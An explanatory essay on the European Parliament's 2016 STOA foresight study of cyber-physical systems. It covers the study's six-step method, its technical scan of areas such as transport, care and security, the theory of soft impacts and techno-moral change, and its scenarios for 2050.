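# Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems: the European Parliament's 2016 foresight study and advanced AI

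## The study, its commissioners and its six steps

*Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* is a foresight study that the European Parliament published in June 2016. It examines how robots, automated vehicles and other computer-controlled machines might change life in Europe by 2050. The Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) requested it. JURI's working group on the legal questions that robots raise, led by the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux, wanted evidence on which rules of civil law, such as liability for damage, would need to change as robots and artificial intelligence (AI) spread.

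Van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos (2016), the three Parliament officials who edited the study, illustrated the problem in *How will robots change our lives?* with a self-driving car that has an accident while taking a child to school with no adult on board. They asked who would be liable for the damage. This legal question shows fairly well what JURI wanted to know.

Delvaux was working toward a resolution. Her draft, Delvaux (2016), *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, is dated 31 May 2016, and the full Parliament adopted the final text on 16 February 2017. What such a resolution can achieve depends on the European Commission, the Union's executive, because with few exceptions only the Commission can propose EU laws. The Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, can only amend, adopt or reject the Commission's proposals.

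Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a majority of all members of the European Parliament ask the Commission to submit a proposal, and members invoked it at the start of *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The Commission may refuse, but it must give the Parliament its reasons. Members can therefore use such a resolution to put a subject on the agenda and describe the legislation they want, but not to impose duties on robot makers or give rights to people injured by robots. Delvaux's draft, for example, has an annex of detailed recommendations for the proposal. The study was further removed from legislation, since it advised members who were writing a request.

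The members cited the study in the opening lines of the resolution, so they knew of it and thought it worth naming. The citation doesn't show which of their recommendations, if any, came from the study.

### The science panel and its staff

The Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) panel, made up of members of the European Parliament, commissioned the study. STOA began in March 1987 as an eighteen-month pilot and later became permanent. Rübig, who became its chairman in October 2014, describes how it works in *Future directions for scientific advice in Europe*. The panel sets the research priorities and approves the studies. Universities, research institutes, consultancies and individual scientists supply the expertise, and one or more panel members oversee each project to ensure that the results are useful to the Parliament. For most of STOA's history, its work was technology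 assessment, which meant finding out what a new technology was likely to do and setting out the policy options.

In April 2014 the outgoing panel decided that it also wanted an explicit role in foresight. It endorsed an action plan that placed STOA in the "agenda-setting phase" of policy, before anyone has drafted a law. Its staff unit became the Scientific Foresight Unit and gained a second team, the Scientific Foresight Service, alongside the panel's existing secretariat. The unit belongs to the Parliament's research service, which dates from November 2013, according to *Parliament's science panel will promote 'evidence-based policy-making'* in The Parliament Magazine. The new team's first report on trends, in January 2015, listed ten technologies that could change people's lives, including autonomous vehicles, graphene and massive open online courses.

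Rübig writes that STOA had to be relevant to committees to keep its legitimacy, which meant working faster. Every study it launched in 2014 was expected to take less than nine months, and most were to take six months or less. Yet in its annual report for 2015, STOA promised to help members prepare for the effects of science and technology 20 to 50 years ahead (STOA, 2016). A study this short can still look fifty years ahead, since foresight of this kind doesn't try to predict. But it leaves little time for new research, and the people doing it will mostly collect and arrange what experts already think.

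The Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) was new to STOA's panel. When the panel grew from 15 members to 24 in 2015, Legal Affairs was one of two committees to gain seats, the other being Culture and Education. Rübig had hoped that panel members would act as ambassadors and urge their own committees to propose projects. JURI's request, made soon after it joined, was the kind he had in mind.

### What counts as a cyber-physical system

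Van Woensel and colleagues define a cyber-physical system as one that links networked computers with robots and AI, and that acts on the physical world and responds to it. A fairly ordinary modern car is an example. Sensors monitor the road, software detects that the car is closing too fast on the one in front, and the brakes go on before the driver has reacted. The policy briefing that accompanied the study (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2016) also gives cars as an example, along with washing machines that select their own cycle, machines that check people into a hotel or hospital, and robots that mow the lawn.

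Van Woensel (2016) describes a cyber-physical system as one that senses its environment, makes decisions and acts with a physical effect on its surroundings or on itself. Plenty of software senses and decides, so the physical effect is the distinguishing feature. AI that runs only as software is therefore not cyber-physical. A program that translates a contract or scores a loan application may do harm, but it does so through the people or other programs that act on its output. If an engineer connects the same program to a robot arm, the combination becomes cyber-physical.

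The boundary is slightly unclear for simple devices. A washing machine that picks its own cycle fits the briefing's looser wording, "machines or mechanisms controlled by increasingly intelligent, computer-based algorithms", even without a network connection, while the editors' definition requires networked computers. This difference matters little, but the wording has larger consequences for advanced AI, because it ties AI to a physical body, and the most consequential AI need not have one.

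Three terms from the debate about advanced AI make that clearer. General AI is AI that can match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. It is a separate idea from the cyber-physical system, because a general AI could run in a data centre without controlling any machinery, while a robot lawnmower is cyber-physical but can only mow. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is a different problem from uncertainty about liability, although discussions of both use the word "control". After the accident on the way to school, a court might spend years deciding whether the manufacturer, the owner or the software supplier should pay, even though people could still easily switch the car off. Long-term risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes lasting harm to humanity as a whole, including extinction.

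### A method on trial

The study followed a procedure the unit had recently designed. Lieve Van Woensel and Darja Vrščaj described it in a concept paper, *Towards Scientific Foresight in the European Parliament* (2015), and the STOA panel discussed the approach at its Strasbourg meeting on 15 January 2015.

Van Woensel and Vrščaj begin their summary of the paper with the side effects of technology. People adopted cars to save time, but cars also brought pollution and accidents. The internet connected people and also changed their language and what they value in personal relationships. Some side effects, such as health risks, can be calculated. Others, which they call soft impacts, are hard to calculate or have no clear chain from cause to effect, so nobody can say who should answer for them. The summary already uses the child alone in the self-driving car as an illustration. If a parliament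 waits until such effects are obvious, it will be legislating on habits that people have already formed. Van Woensel and Vrščaj therefore wanted members to consider a broad range of long-term outcomes early, decide which were desirable, and ask what present action would help bring those about.

They presented all this as an attempt. The unit planned to assess the impact of the first few pilot projects thoroughly before deciding how to use the method in future, and to submit an article about it to a peer-reviewed journal. Van Woensel and Joseph (2017), in *Foresight*, confirm that the robotics study was the first of those pilots. In the conference paper *Socio-Technical Futures for Parliamentary Research*, their colleague Philip Boucher described the method as "experimental" at the stage when projects on cyber-physical systems and assistive technologies were its pilots. In September 2017,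 after the study was published and the resolution adopted, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) still described STOA's decision two years earlier as one "to experiment" with scenarios and backcasting.

These accounts all come from insiders. Van Woensel helped to design the method, edited the first study that used it, and co-wrote the 2017 article that credits the study with helping JURI to prepare its resolution. Her descriptions of how the method works are very well informed, but they are weaker as evidence that it works well.

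### The six steps

Boucher names the steps as topic selection, horizon scanning, 360-degree envisioning, scenario development, legislative backcasting and sense-making. Each group works on what the previous group handed over.

**Topic selection** is up to the politicians. The STOA panel decides what to study, and a committee can propose a topic. Van Woensel and Joseph say a good topic is one that might cause disruptive change in society. JURI supplied the topic for this study, which was urgent because JURI's working group was already sitting. The next step begins with a subject, a time horizon (here 2050) and a group of members waiting for the answer.

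Technical experts carried out the **horizon scan**, a structured search for emerging developments and their possible effects. They wrote briefing papers on seven areas in which people use cyber-physical systems, including healthcare and transport. The security paper, Henshaw and van Barneveld's *CPS for community security and safety* (2016), is about ten pages long. Each paper was meant to describe the technical trends in its area and then give an initial assessment of their consequences. All the later steps built on these papers, so a development that no expert wrote about could enter the study only if someone raised it at one of the later workshops.

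**360-degree envisioning** is a facilitated brainstorming session that looks at the subject from every side. The technical experts present the state of the art and discuss it with people from other disciplines, especially social scientists, and with stakeholders, who are people the technology would affect or who have an interest in it. To keep the group from focusing only on the aspects it prefers, the facilitators use a checklist called STEEPED: social, technological, economic, environmental, political, ethical and demographic.

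Foresight practitioners have long used shorter versions of that list, such as STEEP, which has the first five headings. This version adds ethics and demography. A group of engineers discussing self-driving cars on their own might cover only two or three of the seven headings, but each one raises relevant questions. Social questions include what happens to family life when children travel alone, and technological ones include whether the car can cope with snow or hackers. The economic heading covers the effect on taxi drivers, and the environmental heading covers both cleaner driving and the extra traffic if empty cars start running errands. Political questions include who writes the rules for cars that cross borders, and ethical ones include whom the car should protect when it cannot protect everyone. The demographic heading covers older people who can no longer drive and could regain their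 mobility.

Van Woensel and Joseph claim that STEEPED ensures the exploration of all possible outcomes, which no checklist can do. STEEPED makes people consider a subject from seven perspectives, but what they notice still depends on who takes part. By their account, the session usually ends with long lists of hopes and fears, covering intended and unintended effects, including soft impacts.

**Scenario development** is meant to make the lists of hopes and fears concrete, because they are too vague to legislate from. Professional scenario developers turn the possible consequences into a set of different imagined futures. They write these exploratory scenarios to provoke questions, not to make predictions, and assign them no probabilities. Participants then explore each scenario to find what would go well and what would cause trouble. They pass on a list of opportunities and challenges that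 is shorter and more specific than the one they started from, because each item now belongs to a particular scenario.

With **legal backcasting**, the work moves from experts in technology and society to people who know European law. In futures studies, backcasting usually means choosing a desired future and reasoning backwards to the measures that would lead there. The unit's staff used the term more loosely, working back from the concerns raised by the scenarios, desirable or not, to existing laws that might need review. The result was a list covering seven policy areas, with the likely issues in each, the parliamentary committees that would have to deal with them and the legislative acts in question.

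The staff did not draft any legal texts. As the European Parliamentary Research Service explains in the 2016 briefing, the list leaves open which instrument would be right in each case: new European legislation, an amendment, national law, an international convention, or a softer measure such as a code of conduct or a technical standard. According to the study's abstract, many effects of these machines do not translate easily into legislation, because people dispute whether they are harmful, who should be accountable for them, and whether they are a public concern. The method's designers had put these soft impacts near its centre, but they are the material most likely to be lost at the step that produces something a legal committee can use.

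Staff and politicians share the last step, **sense-making**. The unit puts the findings into forms that busy members might read, and the members decide what, if anything, to do about them. Besides JURI, van Woensel and her co-editors intended the study for seven committees: agriculture, employment, the internal market, industry and research, international trade, civil liberties, and transport. Several of them would be writing formal opinions on Delvaux's draft, and the editors offered the study to help with these.

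### Who did the work, and when

The study formally groups the middle four of its six steps into three phases: a technical horizon scan, a phase on soft impacts and scenarios (including the envisioning session), and legal backcasting. Topic selection came before the first phase, and sense-making after the last.

Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, handled the scan and the scenarios. Its catalogue entry, *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), describes the job as developing scenarios for 2050 together with the related social and ethical aspects. Scholars from Maastricht University analysed the soft impacts. The Parliament's own staff did the legal work and managed the study.

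STOA held the envisioning workshop in Brussels on 14 January 2016 and the scenario workshop on 18 February. By June, the study had produced a main report of 48 pages plus annexes, and a separate policy briefing that set out the legal findings and ended with a chapter on ethics. A short video accompanied them, and STOA added a set of animated infographics in 2017.

Delvaux's draft resolution is dated 31 May. Technopolis lists the study under 1 June, and the Parliament's staff announced it on their blog on 30 June. Delvaux therefore had a complete draft before the study that was to inform it was in public circulation. She may still have drawn on the study, since STOA's experts regularly present interim results to committees, by Rübig's account, and both workshops had taken place more than three months before the date on her draft. But anything the study contributed to that draft must have reached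 her as work in progress. The finished version came in time for the other committees' opinions and for the eight months of amendment that followed.

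## The technical scan of seven application areas

Seven outside experts each wrote a briefing paper for the horizon scan with Technopolis staff. The papers covered disability and daily life, healthcare, agriculture and food, manufacturing, energy and critical infrastructure, logistics and transport, and community security and safety. Fred van Houten of the University of Twente wrote on manufacturing with Chiel Scholten. Eldert van Henten of Wageningen University wrote on agriculture with Christien Enzing, who also worked on the logistics and transport paper with the British consultant Haydn Thompson. Michael Henshaw of Loughborough University wrote on security with Joost van Barneveld.

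The experts prepared the scan for STOA's envisioning workshop in January 2016, so it describes technology roughly as it stood at the end of 2015. Later in 2016, Lieve Van Woensel summarised several of the papers for general readers on the Parliament's blog, with Brian Kelly and Sarah McCormack as co-writers. They added their own examples, some more recent than the papers.

### Factories, farms and the power grid

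The manufacturing paper is about Industry 4.0, a German label for a fourth industrial revolution in which machines, parts and products exchange data over a network. According to Van Woensel and Kelly, sensors will get smaller in the near term, and each one will be able to have its own internet address through IPv6, the newer addressing system. They date IPv6 to 2012, when the large network operators switched it on, though engineers had specified it in the 1990s. They expect data to then become an asset that manufacturers compete over, much as Google and Facebook do.

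In the longer term, machines that learn, combined with 3D printing, could let a factory make goods to each customer's order. Van Woensel and Kelly worry that this will feed consumerism and that the things people buy will mean less to them. This is an odd concern to put before a legal affairs committee, but a good example of a soft impact. They are more hopeful about work. Physical strength would matter less and digital skill more, and people in less physically demanding jobs might live longer and retire later. They don't discuss what would happen to a fifty-year-old machine operator who is strong but lacks digital skills.

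*Will robots change the face of agriculture and food production?* (Van Woensel and McCormack, 2016) begins with fairly modest changes. Drones check plant health so that farmers can spray insecticide only where it is needed, and lighter machines compact the soil less than today's. Better sensors detect disease in food, and fewer people handle it. As the machines become more autonomous, they will work alongside people and animals, and someone will have to be responsible for any injuries. Milking machines had already replaced one form of daily contact between farmers and cows, and Van Woensel and McCormack ask how further automation would affect the ethics of keeping livestock.

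They also expect robots to replace low-skilled and semi-skilled farm workers, and an equal number of new jobs to appear, such as jobs for agricultural robot engineers. Even if the totals match, few fruit pickers who lose their jobs will become engineers.

The study's expectations for energy go back at least to December 2011, when acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, described a grid on which cyber-physical systems coordinate many renewable producers. This coordination has to be automated because a grid must balance supply and demand from second to second, and a control room can manage a few large power stations by hand but not a million solar roofs. A more immediate energy saving comes from equipment that shuts itself down when nobody is using it, which Van Woensel and McCormack think governments will mostly have to require by law.

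An attacker who gets into the control software can also control the power supply. Hackers did this in western Ukraine in December 2015, a few weeks before the workshop, and cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers.

### Care, and the patient who refuses

The two care areas, daily life with a disability and healthcare, overlap considerably, and an ageing population increases the need for both. Machines already did some of this work. Van Woensel and McCormack (2016), in *What if I had to put my safety in the hands of a robot?*, describe devices that monitor the body and deliver the right medicine when needed. The academy's 2011 paper described doctors diagnosing patients remotely and treating more of them at home. A robot that takes over more of a nurse's work is further off, and it raises a question from the scan that simpler devices don't, namely whether the robot may override the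 patient's wishes.

Suppose a robot looks after a man of 88 who lives alone, and one evening he refuses his heart tablets. The robot could remind him again, tell his doctor or his daughter, which he may resent, or try to force him, for instance by keeping the front door locked until he swallows them. A human nurse has the same options, but medical law gives her a fairly clear starting point. An adult who understands the decision may refuse treatment, even foolishly. This doesn't apply to a patient who can't understand it, for example because of dementia, so somebody has to judge whether he can.

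A robot's makers have to decide much of this in advance, for thousands of patients they will never meet. If they program it always to obey, it will let a confused man walk out into the snow, but if they program it to intervene whenever it calculates a danger, it will overrule people who know what they are doing. It could refer doubtful cases to a nurse by phone, which seems the best of the options, though this would require some of the labour the robot was meant to save.

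Engineers call a machine autonomous when it needs little supervision, while doctors use "autonomy" for a patient's right to decide, so a more autonomous machine can leave a patient with less autonomy. STOA's *Assistive technologies for people with disabilities* (2018), a follow-up study, discusses autonomy again, along with liability and privacy. Most assistive devices aim to restore a disabled person's autonomy, but STOA's experts saw a risk that this could lead to isolation. Someone who no longer needs help with shopping, for example, may no longer have visitors. The experts also thought the distinction between restoring an ability and augmenting it was becoming less clear as assistive devices converge with prosthetics.

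### Automated vehicles, one step at a time

*How will robotics applications change the transport of people and goods?* (Van Woensel and Kelly, 2016) starts with equipment that drivers already had, such as sensors that warn of a cyclist in the blind spot, and traces the development to fully self-driving vehicles. Lorries and warehouses would also become automated. Emissions would fall because lorries would run fuller and avoid traffic jams.

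*Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* argues that human error causes most crashes, so a computer that takes over driving decisions should prevent many of them. A cautious reader in 2016 might have expected some truth in this, but the conclusion doesn't follow directly, because a computer that never gets tired or angry can still make mistakes that no person would make.

They cite the fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot as a case of too much faith in the technology. The crash became public only on 30 June 2016, so the example came from them rather than the experts. The Tesla drove under the white trailer of a lorry crossing the road, though Van Woensel and McCormack wrote in November that it had failed to recognise another car against a bright sky.

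The scan approached the regulation of such vehicles step by step, as they take over more of the driving. Each step changes who is likely to pay for an accident, though a blind-spot warning changes very little. The driver still drives, and if she hits someone, she or her insurer normally pays, unless the equipment was defective.

Liability is hard to settle when the car steers and brakes but the driver has to keep watch. After a crash, the manufacturer can argue that the instructions told the driver to stay alert, and the driver can reply that nobody stays alert for hours with nothing to do. Drivers' over-trust in the car is therefore a legal problem as well as a safety problem. Once the car needs no driver, as when it takes a child to school, nobody in the car can be at fault. The claim then has to go to one of the companies behind the car or to the owner, who may have failed to install the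 latest update.

Going step by step lets governments permit one stage, study the accidents and then decide about the next. Van Woensel and McCormack report that Germany, Sweden and the UK had already reviewed their laws so that companies could test driverless cars on public roads, and that some manufacturers were accepting responsibility for accidents. A manufacturer can withdraw a voluntary promise, though, which is a good reason to write that responsibility into law. A drawback of the approach is that drivers may spend years in the half-automated stage, where trusting the car too much is most dangerous.

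Van Woensel and McCormack name the driver, the manufacturer and the car as candidates for liability. A car can't pay damages unless the law lets it own property, an idea that came up again in the 2017 resolution.

### Hacking, surveillance and armed robots

Henshaw and van Barneveld's paper on security and safety covers the widest range of machines, from medical pumps to military robots. Much of the danger they describe comes from connecting information technology, which stores and moves data, to operational technology, which runs machinery such as valves, motors and brakes. Operational technology usually has weaker security, partly because engineers long kept it off outside networks and saw little need to protect it. When a company connects the two, an attacker who gets in through an office computer may be able to reach the machinery.

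In *Will autonomous machines make us safer?*, Van Woensel and McCormack (2016) describe a hacker using an insulin pump to give a patient a fatal dose. They find reassurance in quantum cryptography, which promises nearly unbreakable codes. That seems too optimistic, because quantum cryptography protects messages in transit but doesn't prevent attacks that use a stolen password or a flaw in the pump's own software. It also needs special optical equipment, which is hard to fit into a device worn on a belt. Ordinary encryption and regular updates would probably do more to protect pumps.

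Cyber-physical systems raise concerns about surveillance even when nobody hacks them. They need data to work, and a car's sensors alone can show when people are at home, which way they drive to work and who their friends are. Food packaging that communicates with the fridge can also show what they eat. Van Woensel and McCormack point out that nobody yet knew whether governments or companies would link such records together. They fear that people who feel watched will change their behaviour, and that worry about surveillance could turn the public against the technology. Surveillance is therefore both a harm to citizens and an obstacle to the technology, though a parliament would presumably care more about the harm to citizens.

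It is hard to tell from a drone's hardware how it will be used. Governments fly drones to patrol borders, and Van Woensel and McCormack note that the same monitoring can help relief workers reach refugees. Criminals can use drones to deliver munitions. Someone had already landed a drone carrying radioactive sand on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office, and the Tokyo police had begun catching rogue drones in nets.

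The most serious concern in this area is that a military robot could mistake civilians for opponents. In *Aiding designers, operators and regulators to deal with legal and ethical considerations*, Henshaw, Siemieniuch and Sinclair (2012) examined how to design legal and ethical behaviour into lethal autonomous systems, and doubted whether existing work covered the problem.

The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish combatants from noncombatants. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, told Scientific American that he could see no way for autonomous robots to do this. A robot would have to recognise a rifle and also understand what the person carrying it is doing and why, which is harder. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect his animals, and a surrendering soldier may still be holding his. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, but it helps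 much less with judging intentions than with identifying weapons.

Van Woensel and McCormack end their August article by saying that the good and bad effects of these technologies might balance out, leaving the world neither safer nor more dangerous. Probably no one could have reached a firmer conclusion, because so many of those effects depend on who owns the machine.

### How the figures have held up

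The scan gives a figure of €1.25 trillion in added value for European manufacturing by 2025. The same figure appears in a 2015 report by the consultancy Roland Berger for the Federation of German Industries, as the gain if European industry handles digitisation well. The report also gives a loss of €605 billion if industry handles it badly. Although 2025 has passed, nobody can check the figure against the national accounts, because it compares a Europe that digitises with one that doesn't, and statisticians can measure only what happened.

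The forecast that the population over 85 will triple by 2050 is much firmer, even though it looks further ahead. Everyone who will be over 85 in 2050 was already over 50 when the study came out, so the forecast depends on how long they live and how many migrate, not on future births.

Some of the numbers in the articles are weaker. Van Woensel and Kelly state as fact, without a source, that 90% of all jobs will require at least some digital skills by 2020. That date has passed, but the claim is too vague to test because it is unclear whether, for example, a cleaner who checks her shifts on a phone would count.

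Van Woensel and McCormack wrote that Uber was already planning to replace 160,000 drivers with driverless cabs. Instead, Uber sold its self-driving unit to the company Aurora in December 2020, and millions of people still drive for Uber. Driverless taxis built by other companies now carry paying passengers, some of whom book through Uber.

Van Woensel and McCormack wrongly write that the share of Dutch workers in agriculture fell from 30% to 2.6% "since 1990". The share in 1990 was already roughly 5%. The year is probably a typo for 1900, when 30% would be about right. The error matters a little because such a fall within 25 years would suggest that machines can eliminate most of a sector's jobs in half a working life, while the real decline took about a century.

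### AI as a part of the machine

In all these areas, AI is a component that makes a familiar application more autonomous. The car needs less driving, and the factory can vary its products without being reset by a person. Van Woensel and Kelly mention machine learning, the technique by which software picks up patterns from data, and 3D printing as the two things that make customised goods possible. The experts analysed the technology by application and treated AI as one of the reasons each application would improve.

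In August Van Woensel and McCormack asked whether people are safe near machines that have no moral code to follow. By November they expected a robot to decide what is ethically right much as a human would, depending on its programming. This led them to ask who should write the ethical guidelines.

It's a fair question about a machine that follows written rules, but it fits machine learning less well, because developers who train a system on examples don't write most of its behaviour and can't simply read it from the trained system. Even if they choose the guidelines carefully, the system may not follow them in a situation they never tested.

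Van Woensel and McCormack write that most fatal accidents with factory robots happen during maintenance, when a robot moves in a way the worker did not expect. They conclude that people must be able to predict what a system will do in order to control it. In a factory, this mostly means knowing where the robot's arm will swing next, and a fence or a cut-off switch removes much of the risk.

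## Soft impacts and the four scenarios for 2050

The study's second phase dealt largely with what its staff called soft impacts, which are changes in people's habits, relationships or values that result when a machine works exactly as its makers intended. A fence that protects workers from a robot arm swinging the wrong way doesn't help with such changes. Dutch scholars, above all Tsjalling Swierstra, a philosopher at Maastricht University, had been developing the idea for some years, and their version is more precise than the study's.

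### What makes an impact soft

In *Risk and Soft Impacts*, Swierstra and te Molder (2012) try to explain why policymakers take some worries about technology more seriously than others. They consider how people evaluate an impact, estimate it and judge what caused it. Hard impacts have fairly clear answers on all three points, but soft impacts don't.

If the brakes fail on a self-driving car taking a child to school and the child breaks a leg, everyone agrees that this is bad. Engineers can estimate how often it will happen per million kilometres, and investigators can usually trace the injury to a worn part or a software error. But even if the brakes always work, parents and children could lose the twenty minutes a day in which they used to talk. Some families would regret this and others would be glad of the extra sleep, and there is no unit for measuring the loss. It would also be hard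 to blame the manufacturer, which only sold the car, when the parents chose to stay at home.

Swierstra and te Molder argue that responses suited to hard impacts have become standard. A government that wants to stay neutral between ways of life can easily act to prevent broken legs, because they are bad on almost any view of the good life, but it hesitates to say how families should spend the morning. Regulators also want numbers, and courts need a defendant. Worries about soft impacts therefore tend to be treated as private matters, or as feelings that better information will cure.

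The government has some reason to hesitate, since few people would want a parliament to decide how they talk to their children. But driverless school runs also depend on public decisions, such as whether a child may legally travel alone and whether the street outside the school has room for pedestrians or for a queue of empty cars. Each of these decisions favours some ways of spending the morning over others, so it seems better to discuss the effect on families beforehand than to produce it by accident.

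In a footnote, the study gives health, environment and safety as examples of soft impacts. Van Woensel and Joseph used the same examples in September 2017. This is odd, because the literature on soft impacts usually gives these three as examples of hard impacts. Van Woensel and Vrščaj's own concept paper had counted health risks among the calculable side effects.

The footnote better fits an effect like slow pollution. If dozens of factories each release a little of a carcinogen over thirty years, scientists may struggle to measure the harm or to say which factory caused it. Yet nobody disputes that cancer is bad, so in Swierstra's terms this is a hard impact with poor data. The footnote's examples leave out moral disagreement, which more data won't settle. The study's abstract is closer to the theory, since it mentions disputes over whether an effect is harmful at all. A committee that relied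 on the footnote alone might look for poorly measured health risks, which regulators already know how to handle, and pay less attention to the changes the phase was supposed to find.

### When the standards change too

Soft impacts are also hard to judge because a technology can change the values people judge it by. Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink called this techno-moral change in *Exploring Techno-Moral Change* (2009), using the example of a pill against obesity.

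A weight-loss pill is a good example of a soft impact because many people think, fairly or not, that someone who is very overweight should simply eat less. A cheap, safe pill could weaken that view, since weight would no longer seem a matter of willpower. People might also start to blame those who refuse the pill, and insurers might ask why everyone else should pay for their treatment. An ethics committee that relied on the old view of responsibility to approve the pill would have helped to replace that view. Drugs such as semaglutide have since made this a practical debate.

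The clearest historical case is probably the mechanical ventilator, which changed the meaning of death although nobody designed it to. Doctors used to treat a person as dead when the heart and breathing stopped for good. Ventilators could keep a body breathing after the brain had permanently stopped working, so the old test no longer gave a clear answer. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a test based on the brain, and most countries have since adopted some version of it.

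Technology can strengthen existing standards as well as weaken them. People in the United States had rarely needed to defend their privacy until cheap cameras and gossip newspapers spread. In 1890, two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, responded with a famous argument for a legal right to privacy.

Scenarios for 2050 therefore need to include changes in morality as well as in machines. In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (2010), Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding proposed a way to do this. The scenario writer first describes current practices and the moral views that go with them. She then introduces the new technology, uses the patterns of earlier controversies to work out which arguments it would provoke, and judges how people would plausibly settle them. That settlement becomes the starting point for the next round, in which a later technology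 arrives in a society with slightly different morals.

STOA's participants met for two one-day workshops and judged future technologies by the values of early 2016. They were asked to identify what the public might come to worry about, but techno-moral change makes worry an unreliable guide. People may stop worrying because a danger turned out to be small, or because they have got used to something they were right to dislike. Many people found test-tube babies alarming in 1978, and most Europeans now see nothing wrong with them. That change was an improvement, but others may not be. People in 2050 might accept constant monitoring at work because they have learned that it is harmless, or only because they have never known anything else.

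Prediction can't settle which generation is right. That requires arguments about monitoring itself, such as how it affects a worker who wants to complain about her boss. The theory does give a parliament some warning of which standards are likely to come under pressure, while there is still time to decide whether to protect them by law.

### What the January workshop expected

Some of the worries at the envisioning workshop in January were predictable, such as privacy and jobs, which the technical scan had also covered. Van Woensel and Joseph later credited the study with inspiring ideas that fed public debate, including a tax on the value robots add, to compensate for lost jobs. Such a tax could replace some of the lost income, but it would do less about softer losses, such as a 55-year-old welder's loss of his workmates and the work he was good at.

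The workshop listed concepts that technology might unsettle, including the human, the body, disability, nature, security, and the line between public and private. People rarely think about these concepts until a case comes up that doesn't fit them.

The question of whether a device can be part of someone's body had already come up in 2004, when the British passport office objected to electronic equipment in the artist Neil Harbisson's photograph. Harbisson, who sees only in shades of grey, has an antenna attached to his skull that turns colours into sound, and he persuaded the office that it was part of him. The distinction matters because the law generally treats damage to a person's body as more serious than damage to their property. As prostheses acquire sensors and software, courts may have to decide whether damage to one is bodily injury or property damage.

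The case of Oscar Pistorius, a runner who had both lower legs amputated as a baby, raised a similar difficulty about disability. In January 2008 the international athletics federation banned him from races against able-bodied runners because it thought his carbon-fibre blades gave him an unfair advantage. A sports court overturned the ban that May. If powered limbs come to outperform natural ones, whether someone is disabled may depend less on missing a limb than on being able to afford a powered one.

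It is just as hard to say what is natural on a farm. A milking robot lets a cow decide when to be milked, which seems closer to natural behaviour than following a farmer's timetable, but she may also go all day without human contact. Security has become ambiguous at home, where a camera over the front door protects the owners against burglars but exposes them to anyone who gains access to the recordings.

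The home has traditionally been a private place where others can't see or hear what happens. After a man died at a house in Bentonville, Arkansas, in November 2015, the police asked Amazon for recordings from a smart speaker there. A device bought to play music can thus become a possible source of evidence for the police. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and the home together, which made obvious sense when walls provided most of that privacy.

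### Easier and cheaper

The study also describes two ways people's behaviour could undo the benefits of these machines. People do more of something when it becomes easier, so a choice can be "smart for one" and "dumb for all". They also consume more of something when it becomes cheaper.

Navigation apps are an everyday example of the first. A driver who takes a side street to avoid a jam saves five minutes. When an app offers the same shortcut to thousands of drivers, the side street fills up too, and residents can't get out of their drives. In January 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed about sixty streets to outsiders at rush hour for this reason. The problem arose even though the drivers had acted reasonably and the app had worked.

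Self-driving cars could have a much larger effect, because they remove the need to pay attention, which is one of the main burdens of driving. In *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Mustapha Harb and colleagues tested this idea by giving 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for a week in place of a self-driving car. The chauffeur could also run errands alone. The distance driven rose by 83%, and about a fifth of the increase came from trips without a passenger. Such a small, short experiment can't show how a whole country would drive, since the novelty would wear off and owners would have to pay for their cars. But the result is in the direction one would expect from the foresight study's mechanism.

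The second mechanism was described in 1865, when the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. If a car needs 20% less energy per kilometre, driving it 25% further cancels the saving, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Driving it 50% further uses 20% more energy than before. If the distance driven rose by 83%, as in the chauffeur experiment, cars would have to use about 45% less energy per kilometre to keep total energy use the same.

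Economists usually find a weaker effect for fuel efficiency alone, with drivers offsetting perhaps a tenth to a third of the saving by driving more, so efficiency still reduces fuel use. The danger arises when driving becomes both cheaper and easier, as it would in a car that needs less fuel and no driver. This casts some doubt on the hope that automated lorries will reduce emissions by running fuller and avoiding jams, because they would also make freight cheaper. Shops might use the savings to offer more deliveries, including of goods that customers intend to return.

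The increase in emissions also complicates the distinction between hard and soft impacts. Emissions are easy to measure, and almost everyone agrees that they are harmful. Yet the increase comes from millions of people making small, individually sensible choices, so assigning responsibility for it is nearly as hard as for the lost conversations on the school run. Legislators can still respond, for example with a road charge for empty cars, because the harm is clear enough to justify one.

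### Four imagined futures

The scenario developers then wrote four exploratory scenarios. One covered health and disability, one farming, one manufacturing and security, and one energy and security.

Security appears twice, each time with something that, according to the technical scan, an attacker could disrupt. None of the four scenarios is mainly about transport, even though it was one of the scan's seven areas and the self-driving car was the designers' favourite example. Cars could still play a part in any of them.

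A scenario can show an ethical conflict that a list of impacts tends to hide. A list might include "greater mobility for disabled people" under hopes and "less acceptance of disability" under fears, and each entry is easy to agree with. An invented story, not one of the study's four scenarios, shows how the hope and the fear can be connected.

In 2050 Marta, who can't use her legs, puts on a motorised suit every morning and walks to the office. The suit let her return to the job she lost after an accident, and she'd never part with it. Her colleague Pavel tried one, found it painful and went back to his wheelchair, which he'd been happy with. One Monday the lift is out of order. The building manager is in no hurry to repair it, because nearly everyone can take the stairs now, and he asks Pavel, quite kindly, why he doesn't just get a suit like Marta's. Pavel works from home that week, and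 on Thursday he misses the meeting at which Marta becomes his team's new manager. She wonders whether to make a fuss about the lift.

Nobody in the story has behaved very badly, and Marta's suit is plainly a good thing, but its success has moved the duty to adapt from the building's owner to Pavel. The building manager's question would have sounded rude when most disabled colleagues used wheelchairs, and now it sounds practical. This is a small example of techno-moral change. A workshop discussing the story could turn the vague fear about acceptance into the more specific fear that owners may neglect step-free access once most people no longer need it. A lawyer can then check which laws require such access and whether they would still protect Pavel.

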